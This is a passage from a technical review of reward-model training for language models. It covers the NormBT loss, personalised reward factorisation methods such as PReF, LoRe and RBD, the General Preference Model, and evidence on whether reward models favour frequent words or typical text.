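Reasoning accuracy rose by 5.3 points on average. Accuracy in the other categories changed less and sometimes fell. With Llama on Skywork, it fell by 2.2 points in one chat category and by 1.1 in safety. Xie and colleagues also trained ten models on half of the Unified-Feedback sample, with five random seeds for each loss. The reasoning gain was 5.2 points with a standard error of 2.1, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Among the RewardBench pairs that only one of the two models ranked correctly, NormBT's advantage was greatest for pairs that were close together.

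NormBT was compared with three other changes to the loss, and also combined with each. The first requires the gap between the rewards to exceed the difference between people's ratings of the responses. The second weights the loss by that difference. The third, label smoothing, treats each label as slightly uncertain. With Gemma on Unified-Feedback, adding NormBT raised reasoning accuracy from 73.0 to 77.0 for the first, from 78.1 to 80.8 for the second and from 72.3 to 81.0 for label smoothing.

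Further tests with the same model and data help to show which parts of the method matter:

| Training method | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 75.4 | 72.3 |
| With LayerNorm before the head | 73.2 | 72.3 |
| With a cap on gradient size | 78.0 | 72.7 |
| With BSR | 74.4 | 72.2 |
| NormBT | 80.7 | 73.6 |
| NormBT without the running average | 65.0 | 67.8 |
| NormBT using states averaged over tokens | 71.0 | 69.7 |
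| NormBT using cosine similarity | 75.4 | 71.9 |

Adding LayerNorm before the head did not help, as expected, since normalisation leaves the angles between responses free to vary. Capping the gradient gave about half of NormBT's gain in reasoning, so part of the benefit may come from limiting large updates. Removing the running average μ hurt performance most, but that result is hard to interpret. Without μ, the weight is one divided by the distance, so if distances are typically well above 1, the updates also shrink and the model may have learned too slowly.

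The reward models trained with NormBT also selected better responses, according to a larger reward model used as the standard of quality. For each of 1,000 new prompts, Xie and colleagues drew up to 402 responses from a language model and kept the one with the highest reward. The larger model scored NormBT's choices higher than those of any other method. But it was trained on the full Unified-Feedback collection, so it may share some of the smaller models' mistakes. Xie and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning.

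NormBT gives close pairs more weight on the assumption that they contain useful information. Some pairs are close only because the responses are nearly the same and people chose between them almost at random, and NormBT gives those more weight too. Xie and colleagues removed pairs with identical ratings from their data, but the method could do harm on noisier data.

### Which responses the distance bias favours

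The distance bias makes the model learn less from some comparisons than from others. It doesn't directly favour a particular response, because the distance is the same whichever response people chose. Swapping the labels reverses the direction of the update but leaves the distance factor unchanged.

An indirect effect can still remain, because the head learns fastest from the features that separate distant pairs. Suppose half the training pairs differ only in style, by a distance of 10, and people choose the more elaborate response 70% of the time. The other half differ only in correctness, by a distance of 1, and people always choose the correct response. If the head starts at zero, every prediction error is 0.5, and after one small step using the average gradient, an elaborate style adds 40 times as much reward as correctness does. With NormBT it would add four times as much, so a wrong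 answer in an elaborate style would still beat a correct one in a plain style.

More training would eventually reverse this, because the reward for an elaborate style would settle at 0.85, the log-odds of a 70% preference, while the reward for correctness would keep growing. The distance bias therefore affects how quickly the model learns each preference, which matters because developers usually stop after one pass over the data. Xie and colleagues used stochastic gradient descent, but Adam, a common alternative, adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradients. That would remove much of style's early lead in this example, because each feature has its own coordinate.

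Results on RM-Bench fit this account. In its hard comparisons, the correct response is plainer in style than the wrong one, and in its easy comparisons it is more elaborate. The model trained with the standard loss got 84.6% of the easy comparisons right but only 29.5% of the hard ones, so it strongly favoured elaborate responses. NormBT raised accuracy to 32.5% on the hard comparisons and lowered it to 83.8% on the easy ones. Representation distance may therefore contribute to the preference for elaborate style, but most of that preference remained after the correction. The figures come from one model per loss, so the small drop on the easy comparisons could be chance.

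In recommender training, each item has its own vector, and frequent items get larger ones. The linear head of a reward model doesn't have this effect on responses, because its updates build up in w, which all responses share. If many training pairs differ in the same way, w moves further in that direction, which raises the score of every response with the preferred feature, including those that never appeared in training.

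Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer four responses that agreed with a statement over four that disagreed, then tested them on paraphrases. Models with a linear head ranked all the paraphrased pairs correctly. Implicit reward models, which score a response by the probability a language model gives to its words, ranked only about 2% correctly. With a linear head, a new wording could therefore receive the same preference as one that appeared many times in training, if their hidden states were similar.

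## Scoring responses against a person's vector or a policy's samples

A standard reward model scores every response against the same head, so it applies the same preferences to every user. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) describe the problem in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*. If one user prefers a formal answer and another a casual one, a shared reward gives both answers about the same score and satisfies neither user. Personalised reward models give each person their own target vector. Other methods score a response against the policy's other responses to the same prompt. The target's norm still doesn't affect how a model ranks responses for one target, but it matters when a developer combines several targets.

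### One vector for each person

Most personalised reward models use reward factorisation. A network reads a prompt x and a response y and computes K numbers, written φ(x, y). Each person u has K weights, w_u, and their reward is

r_u(x, y) = w_u·φ(x, y)

If the first number in a response's vector measured formality and the second brevity, a person with weights (2, −1) would like formal, long answers. This is matrix factorisation again, except that a network computes the response's vector from its text. Everyone shares φ, so a new user needs only K weights, which a model can estimate from a few comparisons.

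Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, introduce a version called PReF, in which the weights can take any value. PReF learns φ from many people's comparisons, then estimates a new person's weights from 10 to 20 answers. To reduce the number of questions, it selects pairs of responses for which its prediction is least certain. It did as well with 15 questions chosen this way as with more than 40 chosen at random. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) instead requires each person's weights to be at least zero and to add up to 1. In its simplest form, φ is a linear function of a reward model's hidden state, so each person in effect has their own reward head, a mixture of K shared ones.

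A w_u with a larger norm makes that person's predicted choices more certain. It also gives that person more influence when a developer averages rewards over people, for example to train one chatbot for all of them, because the average reward is the dot product of φ with the average w_u.

Suppose three people judge answers by one feature, formality. Two have a weight of +1 and the third has −3. The average weight is −1/3, so the more formal answer loses even though two of the three people prefer it. If we first scale every weight to norm 1, the weights become +1, +1 and −1. Their average is +1/3, and the more formal answer wins.

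Which result is better depends on whether the third person's weight is large because they care more about formality or just because they choose more predictably. In the Bradley-Terry model, someone with a weight of 1 chooses a response that is one unit more formal 73% of the time, while someone with a weight of −3 rejects it 95% of the time. An ordinary reward model trained on equal numbers of comparisons from all three people would give a third result, a weight of about +0.01, because together they choose the more formal response 50.3% of the time.

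Some personal models score responses by distance instead of a dot product. PAL, which Shenfeld and colleagues tested against PReF, treats the person's vector as an ideal point and ranks closer responses higher. The squared distance between the person's vector q and a response d is ‖q‖² + ‖d‖² − 2q·d, so ranking by closeness is the same as ranking by q·d − ‖d‖²/2, which penalises large response norms. With an ideal point of (1, 0), the three responses from the first example rank in cosine order, with A closest and C furthest. Unlike with a dot product, the person's norm can change the ranking. If the ideal point moves to (10, 0), C becomes the closest.

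### What makes a person's vector large

A person who has answered more questions can end up with a larger vector. Suppose someone always chooses the more formal of two answers that differ by one unit of formality. Without a penalty, the Bradley-Terry loss keeps falling as their weight on formality grows, so the best weight is infinite. With a penalty of w²/2, the best weight is 1.2 after five such choices and 2.8 after 50. If two people had identical tastes, the one who made 50 choices would therefore count for more than twice as much in an average as the one who made five. Regularisation shrinks the vectors of rarely seen items in a recommender for the same reason.

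PReF uses a penalty of this kind, but its main experiments could not reveal the effect because every simulated person in its Attributes dataset had 100 comparisons and every volunteer in its human study had 15. LoRe divides each person's total training loss by their number of comparisons, which stops active users from dominating the shared functions.

A person's norm also depends partly on an arbitrary choice of units. Multiplying everyone's weights by 10 and dividing φ by 10 leaves every reward the same. Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or φ tended to become large during training, which hurt later performance. They added the penalty on the user vectors to prevent this. Scaling everyone's weights by the same factor doesn't change people's relative influence, but training could also rescale a single feature, which can change their relative norms. Suppose two people have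 weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). If the first coordinate of φ shrinks by a factor of 10, the weights (10, 0) and (0, 1) give the same rewards as before, but the first person's norm is now 10 times the second's.

Scaling every w_u to norm 1 would therefore give results that depend on the units of φ. A developer who wants people to have equal influence could instead score the same responses for each person and divide that person's rewards by their standard deviation, which depends only on the rewards.

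Even when the coordinates are fixed, two target vectors can point in very different directions and still rank responses similarly. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* splits 941 people into two halves and fits one reward vector to each half. The cosine between the two vectors was only 0.37, but their scores on new comparisons correlated at 0.92. The vectors probably differed mostly in directions along which responses hardly vary. Components in those directions increase a target's norm but barely change its scores, which is another reason to compare people by the spread of their rewards.

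### Weights that cannot be negative

In LoRe, each person's reward is a mixture of shared reward functions with weights that add up to 1, but some mixtures are stronger than others, so people don't have equal influence. Let f be formality, and let the two shared functions be 3f and −3f. The two people who like formality weight these by 2/3 and 1/3, which gives each of them a reward of f. The third person uses only −3f. The average of the three rewards is −f/3, the same result as before.

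The constraint's drawback is clearer when there is only one shared function, because everyone then has a weight of 1 and the same reward. With signed weights, one function can represent both people who like formality and people who dislike it.

The Reward Basis Decomposition method (RBD) uses signed weights, and its creators compared it with LoRe on 60 simulated people who often disagreed. With one shared function, RBD predicted 89.0% of new choices correctly, while LoRe predicted 50.9%, about the same as guessing. With two shared functions, LoRe reached 88.8%. LoRe's non-negative weights on a function and its opposite can produce the same rewards as a signed weight on one function, so LoRe needed two functions to be about as accurate as RBD was with one.

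### Whether personal vectors improve predictions

RBD splits each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal part:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Setting every δ_u to zero leaves a single reward for the whole population. Comparing accuracy with and without the personal parts directly tests whether they help. Separate penalties limit the size of the shared and personal reward vectors.

The main test used Community Alignment, a dataset of preferences from five countries. The sample had 200 people with a median of 225 comparisons each. All methods scored the same frozen hidden states from an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model.

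| Method | Accuracy on new comparisons | Difference from base model |
|---|---|---|
| Base reward model | 0.640 | – |
| RBD | 0.670 | +0.030 |
| LoRe | 0.608 | −0.032 |

The results for RBD and LoRe are averages over models with 5 to 20 shared functions and five random seeds. LoRe mostly memorised its training data, reaching an accuracy of 0.995 on it. RBD reached only 0.725 on the training data but did better than LoRe on new comparisons.

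The two methods also differed in regularisation, so this comparison doesn't show that signed weights are better. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* tuned RBD's penalties on separate validation data but ran LoRe without its optional pull towards the pretrained reward head. It describes this as the setting most favourable to LoRe. That seems wrong for accuracy, since a strong enough pull should reproduce the base model, which scored higher than LoRe. LoRe came within 0.004 of the base model when it had only one shared function, and so less room to memorise.

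All of RBD's improvement came from the shared part. Removing the personal parts changed accuracy by 0.0007, well within the variation between runs. Removing the penalty on the personal parts didn't help either, so the penalty was not the reason they added so little. The personal parts also gave no gain for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons.

The personal parts did not help new people either. For 60 people left out of training, the shared vector alone had an accuracy of 0.666, and the base model 0.638. Adding a personal part lowered the shared vector's accuracy to 0.654 when the part was learned from five comparisons, and to 0.661 when it was learned from 50. On PRISM, a dataset with more than a thousand people but far fewer comparisons per person, a person's own fitted vector predicted their choices no better than someone else's.

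The study also tested RBD on data with known differences between people, because a method that could never detect personal preferences would give the same null result. For simulated people, a person's own vector predicted 91% of new choices, compared with 52% for one shared vector. The researchers then planted a preference in the real PRISM data by adding a signal to the hidden states and having two groups of people prefer opposite ends of it. Accuracy rose from 0.54 to 0.83, so PRISM has enough comparisons per person for RBD to find a preference of that strength.

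However, the planted preference was very strong. Even the weakest signal tested was half the median norm of the difference between two responses. If such differences were spread evenly over all 4,096 dimensions, their typical component along any one direction would be about 1/64 of their norm, and the weakest signal would be about 32 times that size. RBD could have missed subtler personal preferences, or ones that the frozen hidden states don't represent as a direction.

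The null result conflicts with LoRe's published results, which showed better predictions for both familiar and new users. A bug had inflated those accuracies. LoRe's released code stored the chosen response as plain text but the rejected one as a list, so the rejected text reached the model with brackets and quotation marks around it. A model could pick the right response from this punctuation alone. Correcting the bug lowered LoRe's accuracy on new comparisons from about 0.98 to about 0.59, roughly level with the base model. In private correspondence with the RBD researchers, Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had affected their published figures. All of LoRe's shared functions had also converged on the formatting difference, making it an unwanted shared direction.

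Two other studies report gains from personal vectors. Shenfeld and colleagues asked 28 volunteers to choose between GPT-4o's default answers and versions adapted to their estimated preferences. The volunteers chose the adapted answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). But the study did not compare the adapted answers with answers adapted to the average volunteer or to a different volunteer. If most volunteers shared a preference, such as for shorter answers, a single vector for everyone could have produced much of the gain. PReF's results on PRISM are no better as evidence about real people, because language models supplied the preference labels.

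Lee and colleagues keep LoRe's non-negative weights but represent each person by a probability distribution, which narrows as that person makes more comparisons. On three benchmarks, including PRISM, their method predicted preferences better than LoRe, PReF and a reward model without personalisation. They trained the whole language model instead of using frozen hidden states, so the model may have learned to represent preferences that RBD could not detect. Their method also changes the training loss, so beating an unpersonalised model doesn't isolate the contribution of the personal weights, whereas setting δ_u to zero does.

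### Comparing responses with one another

The General Preference Model of Zhang and colleagues takes the dot product of one response's rotated vector with another response's vector, so it has no fixed target. It rotates the vector separately in each plane formed by a pair of coordinates. If two vectors of norm 1 lie in one of these planes, the score of the first over the second is the sine of the angle from the first to the second. The operation is skew-symmetric, so swapping the responses reverses the sign of the score, and a response compared with itself always scores zero.

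Without normalisation, doubling a response's vector would double its score against every opponent. The response would win and lose the same comparisons, but its average score could rise from 0.2 to 0.4, overtaking a response that averaged 0.3. Zhang and colleagues prevent this by scaling every vector to norm 1.

Because the response vectors have norm 1, no score can exceed 1, which would cap the predicted probability of a preference at 73%. Training therefore multiplies the scores by 10, much as retrievers trained on cosines use a loss scale. The model also has a gate that reads only the prompt and gives each plane a weight of zero or more. Both responses get the same weights, so the gate can't favour the one with the larger vector.

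Scaling the whole vector to norm 1 still lets its norm within each plane vary. With two planes, one response might have norms of 0.95 and 0.31, and another 0.31 and 0.95. At the same angles, each response would have larger wins and losses in the plane where its norm is larger.

An ablation by Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of normalisation on RewardBench accuracy. The table shows the change, in percentage points, when they normalised the vectors:

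| Language model and gate | 2 dimensions | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, with gate | +0.63 | +1.42 | +1.57 | +1.13 |
| Llama 8B, without gate | −0.42 | −0.39 | −0.09 | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2B, with gate | −1.47 | −0.90 | +0.96 | −1.05 |
| Gemma 2B, without gate | −0.59 | −0.60 | +0.24 | −1.08 |

Normalisation consistently helps only the larger model with a gate, although Zhang and colleagues write that this is true of gated models in general. Most of the larger model's gain came from reasoning, where accuracy rose by an average of 4.2 points. Normalisation lowered accuracy in 9 of the 12 other settings.

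These differences must arise during training, because RewardBench accuracy depends only on which of two responses wins, and rescaling a response's vector never changes that. Scaling the vectors of a model trained without normalisation to norm 1 afterwards would leave its accuracy the same. The ablation therefore doesn't show whether large-norm responses had an advantage in average scores, which are what matter for training a policy.

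### Averaging over a policy's samples

To train a chatbot with this model, Zhang and colleagues draw K responses from the policy for each prompt and give each one its average score against all K. Let v be the vector of response y, Rv the rotated vector, and v_k the vector of the k-th sample. Dot products are linear, so

(1/K) Σ (Rv)·v_k = (Rv)·v̄

where v̄ is the mean of the sampled vectors. (A gate would multiply each plane by the same weight on both sides.) Averaging the comparisons is therefore the same as scoring the response once against the policy's mean vector. The norm of v̄ cancels in the ranking for one prompt, but it does affect how strongly that prompt influences training. If the samples point in different directions, they partly cancel, v̄ is short and all the scores are small.

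Methods that choose a consensus answer also use the mean of the samples as their target, but they select responses similar to it. The two approaches treat frequent responses very differently. Suppose a policy gives only two responses, A at 0° and B at 60° on the unit circle. Their dot product is 0.5, and the preference score of A over B is sin 60°, or 0.87.

| Share of A among samples | Similarity to mean: A | Similarity to mean: B | Preference score: A | Preference score: B |
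|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.17 | −0.69 |
| 20% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.69 | −0.17 |

Similarity favours whichever response is more frequent, while the preference score puts A ahead both times. Each sample of A adds 1 to A's total similarity and only 0.5 to B's, so a frequent response gets credit for matching its own copies. With the preference score, a response gets nothing from its copies. A's average gets closer to zero as A becomes more common, but its lead over B stays at 0.87. (Zhang and colleagues' formulas don't all use the same sign. This example follows their definition of the score, and the opposite sign would put B ahead both times.)

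The difference would grow during reinforcement learning. Suppose one update multiplied each response's probability by e raised to its score and then renormalised. Similarity would raise A's share to 84% if it started at 80%, but lower it to 16% if it started at 20%. The preference score would raise it in both cases, to 90% and 37%. Frequent responses have an advantage under similarity because the target moves towards whatever the policy produces most often. Their norms don't contribute, since all the vectors have norm 1.

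Frequency can still affect the preference ranking when preferences form a cycle. For example, if responses A, B and C are at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. If the policy produces A 80% of the time and the others 10% each, the average scores are 0 for A, −0.61 for B and 0.61 for C. C ranks first, despite being rare, because it beats the common response. If C were the common response instead, B would rank first.

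Fixing every response vector's norm at 1 didn't prevent a preference for long answers in the General Preference Model. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B for three rounds using either this model or a Bradley-Terry reward model, both with 8 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2.0, answers averaged 3,249 tokens after training with the General Preference Model and 1,969 after training with the Bradley-Terry model. The longer answers won more often against GPT-4 Turbo's (41.5% compared with 38.6%), but less often after a correction for length (39.0% compared with 40.4%). Since the norms were all equal, the General Preference Model's preference for whatever made these answers long must have been in the directions of its vectors.

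### Rescaling each plane

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, try to stop any one plane from dominating training. They sample eight responses for each prompt and compute each response's average score against the other seven in each of three planes. Within each plane, they subtract the group's mean and divide by its standard deviation. The training algorithm then uses the sum over the planes to determine which responses to make more likely. The method allows the planes' weights to depend on the prompt, but the experiments set every weight to 1.

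Rescaling can reverse the order of two responses. Suppose that average scores have a standard deviation of 0.5 in one plane and 0.05 in another, with means of zero. Response P scores 0.5 and −0.1, and response Q scores 0 and 0.1. Their unscaled totals are 0.4 and 0.1, so P leads. Dividing each score by its plane's standard deviation gives P a total of 1 − 2 = −1 and Q a total of 0 + 2 = 2, so Q leads. This is an improvement if the second plane represents something important, such as accuracy. If the second plane contains mostly noise, rescaling makes the noise as influential as the signal. Rescaling also leaves the order within each plane unchanged, so a response can still have an extreme score in a plane because its vector has a large norm there.

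Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and measured how often GPT-4 Turbo, acting as judge, preferred its answers to a set of reference answers on AlpacaEval 2.0:

| Training method | Length-corrected win rate | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model | 41.9% | 40.5% | 1,893 |
| One plane | 44.2% | 41.1% | 1,738 |
| Three planes, rescaled together | 52.3% | 47.9% | 2,104 |
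| Three planes, rescaled separately | 56.5% | 48.3% | 1,600 |

Going from one plane to three, without separate rescaling, accounted for about two thirds of the gain in length-corrected win rate. Rescaling the planes separately added 4.2 points to that rate but only 0.5 to the plain win rate, so it mainly made answers shorter without losing quality. This fits the explanation that a plane associated with length had been dominating the total. Four or six planes did slightly worse than three, which Umer and colleagues attribute to noise in the extra planes. The method also led on three other tests of chatbot answers, including MT-Bench, where it scored 8.33 compared with 7.69 for the Bradley-Terry reward model.

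The three-plane results also depend on a controller that tracks each plane's share of the score variance. If the shares drift too far from their starting values, the controller gives less weight to the planes whose shares have grown and tightens the KL penalty. Without the controller, the length-corrected win rate after three passes over the data was 52.8% instead of 56.5%.

It is unclear why the controller helped so early. It acts only when measured drift exceeds 0.2, but drift in the run without it was 0.04 after two passes and 0.11 after three. Unless drift briefly rose above the threshold in between, the controller should rarely have acted. After two passes, the run without it was ahead by 2.0 points. Some of these differences may therefore be chance variation between runs, and the 4.2-point gain from rescaling the planes separately is not much larger. The evidence for the controller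 is stronger after five passes, when drift without it was 0.27 and the gap between runs was 8.7 points.

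## Whether reward models favour frequent words

Few whole responses recur in a reward model's training data, but individual words do. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tests whether reward models score common words higher, and provides the most direct evidence so far that these models favour anything frequent.

### Scoring the whole vocabulary

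The study tested ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all among the leaders on RewardBench. Four were built on Google's Gemma 2 and six on a version of Meta's Llama 3. Each model scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" That meant about 256,000 answers for a Gemma model and 128,000 for a Llama model. The study then repeated the test with questions about the best thing ever and the worst thing ever.

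Many of the top answers were sensible. The smallest Gemma-based model scored variants of "love" highest, while a Llama-based model from the same developer scored "freedom" highest. Slurs and fragments of computer code ranked near the bottom. Rare words could also score well. The Gemma-based model gave "love" 4.28 and gave 4.22 to "sonder", a word coined in 2012 for the realisation that every passer-by has a life as complex as one's own.

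To test for a frequency effect, Christian and colleagues compared the scores with the logarithm of each word's frequency in written and spoken English. They ran a separate regression for each model and prompt, then repeated the regressions controlling for sentiment, using word lists that record how positive or negative each word is. The table shows how many of the ten models had a significant positive slope, meaning that more common words scored higher.

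| Prompt | Without the control | With sentiment controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 | 2 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 | 5 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 | 8 |

### What the sentiment control leaves

Positive words may be more common in English than negative ones. If so, a model that only prefers positive answers to "best" will also seem to prefer common words. Good answers to "worst" are negative and so would be rarer, which would hide part of any real frequency effect. Controlling for sentiment should then weaken the effect for the first two prompts and strengthen it for the third, and the counts did change this way.

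With the control, 15 of the 30 combinations of model and prompt still had a significant positive slope, down from 25. Chance alone would produce about one. The ten models share base models and training data, so their results are not independent, but some association between frequency and score probably remains, with the strongest evidence coming from the "worst" prompt.

However, the counts of significant slopes are a crude measure. "Best" and "greatest" mean almost the same thing, and the scores for the two prompts correlated highly in every model. Yet after the control, two slopes were significant for one prompt and five for the other, so many slopes may lie close to the significance threshold. If words without a sentiment rating were dropped from the second regression, the smaller sample would also have made significance harder to reach.

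Besides sentiment, importance may also link a word's frequency to how good an answer it is. People often talk about what matters to them, so "family" and "war" are both common words and reasonable answers. Sentiment is also an imperfect measure of quality, since "bad" is as negative as many good answers to "worst" but doesn't name a thing. People's ratings of each answer would be a better control.

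Christian and colleagues had ratings of this kind but used them for a different comparison. The ratings came from EloEverything, a website where visitors had made 1.8 million choices between pairs of Wikipedia topics. People ranked "Technology" about 48th of some 7,500 topics and "Computer" about 96th, while the reward models ranked them about 634th and 1,353rd on average. A strong general preference for common words would not push these two so far down. But Christian and colleagues chose these examples to show where people and models disagree, so they do not test the effect of frequency.

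### From one word to a full response

Reward models train mostly on longer responses, so a single word is an unusual input, and formatting alone may change its score considerably. When Christian and colleagues searched for the highest-scoring three-token answer to the "greatest" prompt, the small Gemma-based model gave 9.4 to "LIFE" with a bold marker before it and a full stop after it. "LOVE" alone scored 4.6, and the model's other highest-scoring single words were all within a point of that.

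Longer searches produced text that nobody would write. One of the highest-scoring answers, at 9.7, began "Ultimate answer & undervalued". If reward closely tracked how ordinary a text is, these searches should have ended in fluent sentences. The search method changes tokens a few at a time and can miss better answers, but the results show that very unusual text can score highly.

The one-word slopes can't be added up to predict a paragraph's score, because the head computes the score from the final hidden state, which depends on how the words combine. The most common words, such as "the" and "of", also appear in almost every long response, so they do little to distinguish one response from another. The regressions therefore suggest that reward models give modestly higher scores to common words as one-word answers, but they don't show whether the models also give higher scores to full responses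 that use more common words.

### Inheritance from the base model

Christian and colleagues suggest that reward models' preference for frequent words comes from pretraining, when a language model learns to give common words high probabilities. A reward model starts with that model's hidden states. The influence would have to be indirect, because the language model computes an answer's probability from the hidden state before the answer, while the reward head reads the state after it. The later state would need to retain some information about how expected the answer was.

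A follow-up shows that reward models inherit preferences between words. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten models on 54 prompts, using word lists from psychology. Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than Gemma-based models did, while Gemma-based models ranked words about relationships, such as "friends", higher. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing. The same differences appeared in the word probabilities of a Llama and a Gemma language model, before and after instruction tuning.

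They also trained their own reward models from the two families with identical data and settings. With 77,000 preference pairs, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and stayed about the same after that. With another dataset, about 100,000 pairs were enough to remove most of the gap. Reward models based on Qwen, a third family, still differed from both after that much training.

This makes leakage plausible but doesn't test whether a preference for frequent words leaks. The follow-up compares the Llama and Gemma families, so any preference they share cancels out. Both were trained on large amounts of English, in which the same words are common, so the comparison wouldn't detect a shared preference for common words. If such a preference comes from pretraining, it should weaken as a reward model trains on more preference data.

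### Annotators who prefer typical text

The people who label preference data may also like familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested this on HelpSteer, a dataset with separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of responses with the same prompt and equal correctness, and measured how typical each response was by its average log-probability per token under a base language model. They then modelled the rating as

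reward = true quality + α × typicality

The estimate of α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another, each with a standard error of 0.07. A response one standard deviation more typical than the other had about a 59% chance of being the more helpful one. In four other datasets, the preferred response was the more typical one in 54% to 62% of pairs. GPT-4 labelled one of those datasets, so not all of this evidence concerns human preferences.

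Two equally correct responses can still differ in quality, and a clearly written one may be both more typical and more helpful. Length could matter too, because the first few tokens of a text are usually the hardest to predict, which lowers the average predictability of short texts. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) found in *Is the Judge Its Twin?* that this effect made the one-word story "Silence" look extremely unpredictable until they included the writing prompt in the calculation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues also include the prompt, but their regression has no term for length.

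Typical text also differs from text made of common words. "Sydney" is a more common word than "Canberra", but "Canberra" is the more typical answer to a question about Australia's capital. Annotators who like typical text would therefore favour common words only where those words suit the context.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues argue that this bias makes trained chatbots repetitive. Reinforcement learning multiplies a response's original probability by e^(β × reward), so a reward that includes α times the log-probability raises that original probability to the power 1 + αβ. With α = 0.57 and β = 10, the power would be 6.7. If one of two equally good responses started out twice as likely as the other, it would become about 100 times as likely.

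This calculation uses the log-probability of the whole response, whereas the regression estimated α for the average log-probability per token. For responses of 100 tokens, the equivalent α is 0.0057 and the power is 1.06, so the first response would remain about twice as likely as the second. The measured bias is much too weak to produce the strong sharpening in the first calculation unless the KL penalty is very small.

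Nik Khah and Bahreini tested whether preference training makes a model favour predictable text when it acts as a judge. They followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through fine-tuning and preference training. The stories the models wrote became more predictable, by 7% to 9% for OLMo-2 and 24% to 25% for Zephyr, as measured by the other family's base model. But when the models judged which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one did not rise by as much as one percentage point in any estimate.

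The test used only ten writing prompts, so an increase of up to 2.7 points on an average pair remains possible. OLMo-2's base model already slightly preferred predictable stories, which suggests that the preference comes more from pretraining than from annotators' taste. The judges were prompted models, so a reward model trained directly on human choices could behave differently.

### Norm as a possible cause

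Christian and colleagues did not test whether common words produce hidden states with larger norms. Norm is an unlikely cause because Llama and Gemma both apply final normalisation. Common words could still score well if their hidden states lie at a smaller angle to the head. Inheritance and annotators' taste could both produce that smaller angle, so the three explanations are not mutually exclusive.

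### Implicit reward models

An implicit reward model compares a response's probability under two language models, the trained one and a reference, which is usually the same model before preference training:

r(x, y) = k [log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and k is a positive constant. The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. For a token w that follows hidden state h, it is

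log π(w) = u_w·h − log Σ_v e^(u_v·h)

where u_w is the token's output vector and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. An implicit reward model therefore stores a vector for each word, like a recommender with a vector for each item. Final normalisation limits the norm of h but not the norm of u_w, so token norms could affect the reward.

A reward model with a linear head generalises from one response to others with similar hidden states, regardless of their words. Razin and colleagues show that the exact words matter in an implicit reward model.

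Suppose a model answers a question with "Yes" (probability 0.4), "No" (0.3), "Sure" (0.2) or "Nope" (0.1), and a training pair prefers "Yes" to "No". Each response's score is u·h, where u is its vector and h is the hidden state. If h stays fixed, one small training step raises the score of "Yes" and lowers that of "No" by the same amount, which we can call one unit. The vectors for "Sure" and "Nope" don't change. Because "Yes" was more probable than "No", the log of the softmax normaliser rises by 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 units, which is subtracted from every log-probability. The net changes in log-probability are +0.9 for "Yes", −1.1 for "No" and −0.1 each for "Sure" and "Nope".

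The model has not learned whether "Sure" is better than "Nope", and the reward for "Sure" has fallen even though "Sure" means the same as the preferred answer. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this for one-token responses. If hidden states are fixed, an implicit model's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of tokens that never appeared as training responses, while a linear head can rank them correctly if their hidden states are well organised.

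They then trained both kinds fully, starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The first three rows of the table are for models trained on UltraFeedback, a general chat dataset, and the others are for models trained on RewardMATH, which contains mathematics problems.

| Training data | Test | Linear head | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar responses | 75.2% | 64.6% |
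| Chat | Paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Similar responses | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

The fifth row is the clearest case of an implicit model failing when the wording changes but the subject does not. The evidence from chat is weaker, because paraphrasing and translation reduced the linear head's accuracy by 8.7 points and the implicit model's by 4.4. The linear head stayed ahead mainly because it had started ahead. Razin and colleagues also attribute the initial gap to wording, since even test responses similar to the training responses use different words. On a new subject, the implicit models did better after chat training, which dependence on wording alone doesn't explain.

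They also tested whether the gap arises because implicit models have the harder job of learning to produce good answers as well as recognise them. This didn't explain it, since on a puzzle about finding a route through a network, implicit models recognised correct answers 99.3% of the time without producing any. Removing the reference model didn't explain the gap either.

A reward model can depend on particular words without favouring common ones. If a word appears equally often in chosen and rejected responses, it gets training updates in opposite directions that tend to cancel, however common it is. Any general preference for frequent words would more likely come from the output vectors the model had before reward training.

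### How token output vectors encode frequency

Language models train with a full softmax over the vocabulary. In a recommender, this kind of training adds the logarithm of an item's popularity to its score, and token vectors contain a similar term. *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head* (2023) found that in GPT-2 and BERT, two older language models, the final normalisation layer adds a fixed vector that points towards the output vectors of common words. *Understanding Token Probability Encoding in Output Embeddings* (2024) found that output vectors share a direction that encodes average output probability, and reported that models learn word frequency very early in training.

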